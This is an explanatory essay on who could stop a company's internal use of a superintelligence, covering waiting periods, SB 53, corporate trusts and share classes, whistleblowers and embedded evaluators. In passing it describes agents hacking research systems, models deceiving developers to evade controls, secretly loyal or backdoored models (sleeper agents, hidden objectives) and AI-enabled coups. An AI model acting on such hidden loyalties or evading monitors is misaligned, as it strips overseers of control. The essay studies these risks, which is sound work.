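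Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier and which research aims at greater capability. During the 14 days, it could still use a new model to do safety research or serve customers. Some of that work, such as finding a better way to detect errors in code, might still help Anthropic develop the next model.

### Where OpenAI's computing power went

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows what can happen when a company restricts only its best model. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks during the same period, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan,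 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra-class models to more secure research systems because of early evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to these models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

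These percentages imply that about 25 of every 100 chips were working on Astra-class models before the restriction. About 15 of those stopped, and about 13 of the 15 moved to other models, so total use fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI concluded that computing power would "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when a company restricts one kind of work. The figures cover a single week and only the reinforcement-learning work that the company analysed, and they don't show whether the 13 chips did equally useful research after they moved.

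The same shift would limit the effect of a waiting period. If a block of chips is worth $9 million a month in research with the new model and $8 million with the previous one, waiting costs the company only $1 million a month. A company could accept that cost, but most of the research would continue. A cap on the computing power that companies can spend on AI research would avoid this problem, because a company couldn't get around it by switching to an older model. The company might use the freed chips to serve customers instead. Lifland sees more promise in these caps than in another of Amodei's proposals, to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

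### Laws that cover internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Its heavier duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that Lawfare describes as a way to spare smaller developers. These companies must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, such as a model evading human oversight. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The companies must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

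SB 53 requires developers to report certain serious incidents within 15 days, whether or not they have released the model. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But the law doesn't require developers to get permission or wait before using a model internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

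The revenue threshold could also exempt an owner that stopped selling its AI. If the company lived on investors' money and its revenue fell below $500 million a year, it would no longer have to report on internal use. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has a similar threshold.

The European Union's AI Act is less clear about internal use. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks from developing and using them, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. But the duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble says the rules shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.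 But it also says that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant rules. A superintelligence that designed products for European customers would probably be covered, but it is uncertain whether one that only built its successor would be.

Amodei's proposed federal law would go further than either. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block internal use as well as public release. Lifland supports this power, but he expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing AI risks is still immature.

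## Charters, boards and investors

Congress has not passed the law Amodei proposes, so the power to stop a company from using its own superintelligence still comes mostly from the company's charter, shares and contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some of this power to people whose job is to put a public mission before profit. The value of this power depends on who could lawfully stop or redirect the system on the day it started work, and whether they would know in time to act.

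### Why ordinary governance fits badly

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect a board, which hires the chief executive and tries to make the shareholders richer. The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should pursue only profit, within the law. Pursuing profit works well when a company can't do much damage before competitors, courts or regulators react, and can pay for the damage it does. A dairy that sells contaminated milk loses customers and compensates the people who fell ill. A company that owned a superintelligence might act before anyone could stop it, and do harm it could never pay for.

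Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion is considering a project that would earn it $50 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so society would be better off without the project. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $15 billion and the project looks profitable to them.

Oliver Hart, who helped develop the theory of ownership as residual control, and Luigi Zingales reject Friedman's argument for more general reasons, summarised in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. They argue that governments can't write rules that make companies pay for all the harm they do to others, and that preventing harm is often cheaper than repairing it. Not burning coal, for example, costs less than removing the pollution from the air afterwards.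 Hart and Zingales want companies to serve their shareholders' welfare, which includes what shareholders care about besides money.

### OpenAI's non-profit parent

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. When it needed more money, it set up for-profit subsidiaries under the non-profit's control and sold stakes in them. Investors agreed to a profit of at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI also promised that licences for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would benefit the non-profit and humanity instead of investors. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

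OpenAI's cap on investors' returns determined who would get the money, but it had no effect on what the AI did. The non-profit's board had the power to stop a project, since it could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back within days.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this structure and turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so it can replace a board that misuses a superintelligence.

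A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. This duty protects directors who give up profit for safety, but does little to make them do so. Courts rarely second-guess how directors strike the balance, and only shareholders can sue over it. *Amoral Drift* notes that the public has no right to sue if the directors betray its interests.

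The attorneys general of Delaware and California asked for additional safeguards before they accepted OpenAI's new structure. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can order protective measures, up to halting the release of a model.

The Foundation has the legal power to stop the company, but it may not learn in time that it needs to. At first, nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board, which kept them well informed but meant that they were largely supervising themselves. The safety committee's clearest power is over releases. If OpenAI used a superintelligence only for its own research, there would be no release to approve, and the committee would depend on OpenAI's staff to tell it what the system was doing.

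### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft originally gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI, and it let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached AGI. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, a company that used its best AI only for research might not have AGI, however intelligent the system was.

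In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel confirmed one, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it could otherwise use until 2030. Microsoft could still use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after OpenAI reached AGI. The agreement therefore gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute it.

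The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run to 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology achieves, so they no longer depend on the panel.

No version of the clause let anyone stop a superintelligence, because its purpose was to divide money and access between OpenAI and Microsoft. The panel was to act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could not have warned anyone about a system that OpenAI kept secret.

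### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company's outside lawyers say its founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The lawyers helped the founders design a trust that would gain the power to choose most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company.

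Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed the month before, the company has five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among all the shares |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
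| T | The trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects three. The founders' single share carries more votes than all the Class A shares together, so the founders fill those three seats. Anthropic told investors that Class A votes will usually not change the result, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

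A majority of the seven founders directs the founders' share of the vote, so four people can control the general vote. If no majority agrees, the founders' share follows the split among Class A votes. A 60–40 result among Class A holders then becomes a 60–40 result overall, so outside investors can affect the outcome. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. Lichtenberg notes that each founder could give away 98 per cent of their stock and still have a say. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent.

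KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic also plans to divide its board into three groups after the founders' time, with one group up for election each year. If the trust's share were gone too, a hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors. This would slow down shareholders trying to remove a reckless board as much as someone trying to seize a superintelligence.

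### Could the trust act in time?

The trustees can't directly order staff to switch a system off. The filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with others who would give the order to management. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), translated from a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block major decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

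The trustees could learn of the company's plans through a right to advance notice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), the charter in force before the share offering required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But a company that uses a superintelligence in its own research isn't transferring it to anyone, so such a rule might not cover the most important decision.

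KSL reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a frontier model in research on stronger models, which gives the two directors time to object. But neither works at Anthropic full time, so they depend on its staff to tell them what the model can do.

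A right to choose most of the directors also gives the trust less control if it doesn't use it. According to loops, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with Amodei, as chief executive, holding the deciding vote in a tie. One of the five trustee positions was also empty.

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, renewable without limit. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four named in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Such people may be good at recognising when a chief executive is evading a question, but judging whether a model is hiding its abilities takes other skills. For that, they would need advisers who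 didn't report to Anthropic's management.

It is unclear whether the trust could prevail in a dispute with the founders. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees side with it.

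The share offering made it easier for outsiders to sue. In Delaware, shareholders who want to sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose normally need to own 2 per cent of its shares. At the offer price of $83, that would have been about $28 billion of Anthropic stock. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. However, a lawsuit over the use of a superintelligence could take years, and the judge would give the directors a lot of leeway.

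### The pull back towards profit

A board that is willing to give up profit at first may not stay that way, a process Hart and Zingales call amoral drift. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and run it more profitably by dropping its safeguards. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $10 a share, or $1,000. She would give $50,000 to prevent the resulting harm, but the chance that her shares decide the outcome is one in 100,000, so she weighs the harm from selling at only 50 cents. She sells, and so do others who feel the same way. Directors who foresee this drop the safeguards themselves to keep their jobs.

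Hart and Zingales suggest defences such as shares with unequal votes and boards that shareholders can't easily replace. Anthropic now has both. A hostile bidder could buy all its publicly traded shares and still not control the general vote.

*Amoral Drift* argues that these defences protect against the wrong people. AI companies depend heavily on scarce researchers and on the technology giants that supply their computing power, and they have given both groups, which the paper calls superstakeholders, a large stake in future profits. These groups don't need votes to influence a company, because researchers can leave and suppliers can withhold chips or money. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff and Microsoft together prevailed over a board that no shareholder could have removed.

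Anthropic's prospectus shows how such pressure could arise. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, without general voting rights. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock in November. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the board stopped selling a dangerous model and Anthropic missed such a target, the company could lose money it was counting on, even without a vote by Google. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence that any supplier has used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic.

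The offering also made a pause more affordable. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the shares it sold, on top of the $131 billion it already had. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, so it could pay that year's commitments more than three times over, leaving aside salaries and other costs. Its total commitments are far larger, so a pause of several years would still need the suppliers' consent.

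Some evidence suggests that Anthropic gives up revenue for other goals. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, quotes a draft of the filing in which the company says it chose not to build image and video generators so it could use the computing power for its research and safety priorities. The company also warns that its decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests. But forgoing these generators is weak evidence against drift, because research on stronger models may be the more profitable use of the chips.

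A superintelligence would change which stakeholders had the most power over the company. Researchers would gain little power by threatening to leave once the AI could do their work. Chip suppliers would matter more, since every copy of the system would need their chips. A company that had escaped pressure from its staff might therefore depend even more on Google or Broadcom.

### Promising the profits in advance

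The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a binding promise by a company to donate part of its profits if they ever become extremely large compared with the output of the whole world. The share donated rises in brackets, as with income tax. The expected cost of signing is low because such profits are unlikely, and signing may earn the company goodwill.

In one illustrative schedule, the company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of it, 20 per cent on those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, the brackets begin at $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion:

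| Annual profit | Donation | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | 12.4% |
| $15 trillion | $3.67 trillion | 24.5% |

A company earning $3 trillion would give nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $360 billion on the remaining $1.8 trillion. The total is about $45 for every person alive.

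The clause gives nobody the power to stop or redirect a superintelligence. It also applies only if the company reports a profit. A company that put all its income into chips and research on its next model might never owe anything, even as it became the most powerful organisation in the world. If it did owe trillions, the money could be hard to collect, because the company's AI would be better at law and accounting than any court.

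Anthropic has taken a simpler route. According to Lichtenberg, it put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund gains whenever the company becomes more valuable, even if the company reports no profit. But 5 per cent is much less than the Windfall Clause would take from extreme profits, and the fund has no general vote because its shares are Class N.

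### The case for shareholder control

The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic take power from investors because their designers expected investors to demand profit at the expense of safety. But investors sometimes press for safety when management resists. According to the Reuters report, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. For years, Meta had resisted shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. Those shareholders couldn't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes.

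Diversified investors also have a reason to be careful. In the earlier example, the company's shareholders could lose at most $1.5 trillion from a $10 trillion disaster. But a pension fund that also owned shares in most other large companies would bear part of the remaining damage and might vote against the project. A founder with nearly all his wealth in one company has no such reason.

Ordinary shareholders can also replace directors who perform badly, whereas the trustees at Anthropic choose their own successors. A board that has to serve humanity can defend almost any decision as good for humanity, while shareholders can at least judge their board by a financial measure such as profit.

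Investors don't seem to lose much money by giving up this control. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that went public with unequal voting rights since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with equal voting rights trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may mainly arise because founders of the most promising companies can demand more power.

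Shareholders would have the least control when a superintelligence first starts work. Most shareholders meet once a year and learn about the company from reports it publishes every three months. By the time they voted, the system would have been running for months. There is therefore a stronger case for giving them power over slow decisions, such as who sits on the board and how much risk the company should take, than over emergencies.

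### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, accepts that shareholders can't govern AGI alone. He proposes that one or more companies develop AGI with shares that people and governments anywhere can buy, while the country where each company is based sets the safety rules. He tentatively prefers this to a government project because it relies on property rights, which people already understand and courts protect. Powerful investors would defend those rights to protect their own shares. Rival countries could buy part of the leading company instead of racing against it.

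Bostrom also argues that ownership would be fairer than under a nationalised project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they shared a nationalised project equally and nobody else got anything, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership, which is only a little more equal, though he expects taxes on the profits to widen the difference. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

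A few people can control a company even if many people own shares in it. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with 1,000, so 2 million founders' shares would outvote a billion ordinary ones by two to one. He would ideally like both profits and votes to be widely distributed. Anthropic's offering comes close to his model on profits, since anyone can buy a stake, but it is far from it on votes because four founders can outvote all the buyers.

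In Bostrom's model, the host government can lawfully block the company from developing or selling an AI system, or shut down work on stronger models until the company meets safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. These promises could make it harder for the government to act in an emergency, because a ban on using the superintelligence might destroy most of the company's value, and investors could challenge it as a seizure of their property. Bostrom also suggests spreading data centres across several countries to make them harder to seize, which would make them harder to switch off too.

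A government project doesn't necessarily face more scrutiny than a public company, which has investors, auditors and journalists asking questions. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

A regulator would still need to hear about a superintelligence before the company had used it for long. California requires summaries of internal risks, but normally only every three months, which could be too late.

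## Checks on the people who control the company

A company's leaders can do little without its employees, who usually know what the company is doing long before any regulator does. A chief executive who wants to hide a dangerous experiment needs engineers to run it, lawyers to keep it out of the filings and managers to stop people talking. Any of them can refuse, resign or tell an outsider. If an AI did all this work, a few people could run the company without anyone else's cooperation.

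### How staff restrain their leaders

Large projects need many people, and at least one of them will probably object to serious wrongdoing. Suppose each person on a project independently has a chance p of reporting it. If the project needs n people, the chance that nobody reports it is

(1 − p)^n

If each person in a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, a project with 500 people has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, while a project with five people has a 95 per cent chance. Adding 10,000 copies of one AI model to the five people might hardly change their chance of keeping the secret, because the copies are likely to all make the same choice about whether to reveal it.

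Real employees are a weaker check than the formula suggests. They are influenced by colleagues who stay silent, leaders can choose people who agree with them, and nobody can report what they don't know about. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb.

Employees also have influence because losing them is expensive. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that complaints from an organisation's members have more effect when those members could leave.

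### The OpenAI crisis of 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

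In this case, the staff used their power against the board, which was legally responsible for holding the chief executive to the company's mission. They also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A law firm's review later attributed the chief executive's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the staff weren't simply overruling a cautious board. Still, the episode suggests that employees restrain whoever they disagree with, even if that isn't the person who needs it.

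If OpenAI had owned an AI that could do the employees' work, their letter would have had little force. The outcome would have depended on whose instructions the AI followed. If it had obeyed the board, Altman would probably have stayed dismissed. If it had obeyed Altman, he could have kept running the research and the accounts after the board formally removed him, without the support of the 700 employees who signed the letter. Microsoft would have had a say in either case, because OpenAI's models ran on its computers.

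Staff still seemed to have some influence in 2026. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, former OpenAI researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI pledged that month to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. They also describe a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, which spread widely online shortly before Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. But Amodei gave two other reasons, the speed of recent progress and the Hugging Face break-in, so it's hard to tell how much the staff contributed.

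### How a few insiders could gain control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group take power. It is mainly about power over countries, but all three could begin inside a company.

The simplest way to avoid these checks is to use a workforce of AIs loyal to particular people. If a chief executive asks a human assistant to keep a safety report from the board, the assistant may hesitate, because the assistant also works for the board. An AI trained to put the chief executive's wishes first would comply, and so would every copy of it in the legal and finance departments.

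The AI could also be secretly loyal to one person. It would appear to serve the company and pass its tests, but favour that person when something important was at stake. If only a few people oversaw its training, nobody else might know. An AI that helped to train its successor might pass the loyalty on, so one act of sabotage could affect every later model.

The third way is exclusive access, in which a few insiders can use a stronger AI system than the board, the rest of the staff or the government can. This makes the other two ways harder to detect, because nobody else can examine the system closely.

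Experiments suggest that hidden loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Hidden aims can sometimes be detected, however. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. These models were far weaker than a superintelligence, which might hide an aim much better.

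The problem could spread beyond the company. Planned Obsolescence predicts that police forces and armies will rely increasingly on AI to defend themselves against other people's AI. If one company's system were far ahead, police and armies might have to rely on it alone. Their government would then be in serious trouble if the system were secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. The company could also keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons, though how plausible this is depends on how fast AI improves.

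People who replaced their staff with AI would lose the people who could help them restrain it. If the AI had aims of its own, they might lose power to it, as discussed earlier. That risk gives sensible insiders a reason not to replace their staff. However, anyone who did so anyway would probably trust the AI too much, and would put everyone else at risk as well.

### Rival companies and AI that refuses

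If several companies had equally good AI, they could limit what the leaders of any one of them could do. If one company used its AI to rig a market, its rivals' systems might detect this, and customers could switch to another supplier. Competition also gives employees more bargaining power. OpenAI employees' threat to leave was credible partly because Microsoft was ready to hire all of them.

This depends on the companies staying evenly matched. Planned Obsolescence says that would be hard to arrange deliberately, and warns that a tighter race leaves companies less time to make their AI safe. Even three evenly matched companies would do little to check what happens inside one another. A rival can't inspect another company's AI for hidden loyalties, and the rival's leaders may not complain about them if they have built hidden loyalties into their own AI.

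Another proposal is to train the AI to refuse illegitimate orders, whoever gives them. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. In the January 2026 version, the company notes that seizures of power have traditionally needed "many hands". It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and to refuse to help, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

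AI that can refuse orders could in some ways be a better check on a company's leaders than human staff. If one employee refuses an order, a leader can look for a more willing one, but all copies of a model are likely to refuse the same order. Unlike employees, the copies also don't depend on a salary that they could lose by refusing.

The leaders whom the AI's refusals are supposed to restrain also control its training, so they could train a version that doesn't refuse and use it privately. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general Claude models and has some specialised models that don't fully fit it. Outsiders would therefore need to check both the published rules and which version the leaders were using.

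An AI can also help with wrongdoing without realising it. If it's told to delete some old files, it may not know that a court has ordered the company to keep them. And in the January constitution, Anthropic told Claude to rule out, for now, reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission, because it didn't think Claude's judgement was good enough. If Claude discovered the court order, it could refuse to delete the files, but it wasn't supposed to call the judge without permission, as a human employee could.

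### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, traces OpenAI's investigation to a September article about Astra. The article described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

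The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. It found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI said in a statement that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

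The researchers deny being the source of the article, and argue that it damaged their own efforts to limit the development of models that people can't monitor. They gave these accounts of their cases:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR.
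- Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He says that senior people at OpenAI knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

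Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and some of the messages may no longer exist. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so employees could have broken a rule that nobody had explained to them.

OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets. Free Press Journal notes that a few weeks earlier, police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a meeting room. But the same phone search that could expose a spy could also expose an employee seeking advice about a safety problem. A company's case for such searches grows stronger as its AI becomes more valuable, so employees of a company that owned a superintelligence might have the least freedom to talk.

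Korbak and colleagues also believe that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. Korbak's group is hardly neutral, but uncertainty about the rules could well have this effect. Someone who doesn't know which conversations are allowed may avoid all of them, including those the company says it wants.

An earlier warning is a better test of whether internal dissent works. Citing The New York Times, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October that two employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is accurate, the employees had found an important weakness and told people who could fix it, but the company didn't fix it in time.

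Constantin reports that the lawmakers also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep its pause on its most capable models until there is independent oversight. The dismissed researchers had therefore drawn attention to the problem. But individual members of Congress can't force a company to answer a letter, let alone stop training a model.

### What the law does for whistleblowers

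American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that AI researchers worry about aren't illegal, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The law offered him little help, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public.

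California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger isn't otherwise illegal. They can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An accountant who noticed that a secret project was using half the company's chips might not qualify. The new protection also doesn't cover telling a journalist or an outside researcher such as Greenblatt.

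A whistleblower can reveal anything an employee can find out, including how the company uses an unreleased model. But it is up to whoever receives the report to stop that use. Retaliation is hard to prove, because a company can nearly always give another reason for dismissing someone. In a company with only ten human employees, the leaders would probably have chosen all of them personally and could easily guess who had talked.

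### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators from another organisation could replace some of these missing employees, and the company's leaders couldn't simply fire them as they could an employee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team from an organisation such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. The team is supposed to check that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how Anthropic trains them. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, according to Amodei's second essay on the subject. Sam Altman made a similar public commitment for OpenAI on 12 September.

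Evaluators with this access can see much more than a regulator who reads a quarterly summary. They might notice that a model is working for one executive, or that its training data has changed without explanation. The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that access to weights and training data could decide whether evaluators find a hidden loyalty.

Evaluators can report a problem, but none of the tasks Amodei lists for them involves stopping the company, so someone else has to act. Their access is also voluntary, so a company could withdraw it during the dispute in which they were most needed. Amodei proposes that Congress make that access compulsory.

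Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Bank supervisors can also order changes, but that power isn't always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Supervisors might have much less time to get problems fixed at a company using a superintelligence.

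A small team of evaluators can't read everything either. Anthropic's staff see only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that its monitoring flags. Evaluators would have to rely on AI to search the rest, and if they used the company's own AI, any hidden loyalty it had could distort the search too. Using a rival's AI would avoid that problem, but the company might refuse to share its secrets with it.

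Better monitoring could at least give them earlier warning. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the events of the Hugging Face break-in, its new monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours beforehand. An evaluator who saw the alert immediately would have had time to persuade someone to shut the agents down. But OpenAI ran this test already knowing what had happened, and the next incident may look quite different.

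### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team makes sure the monitoring works, and an independent outsider audits it. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and ensures that management fixes the problems.

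The checks begin during training, so they could cover a superintelligence that the company never releases. The accord makes the board committee responsible for stopping anything dangerous. This would help if managers were hiding a problem from the board, but less if the danger came from someone who controlled the board. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, signed for Meta and has enough votes to replace the directors on such a committee.

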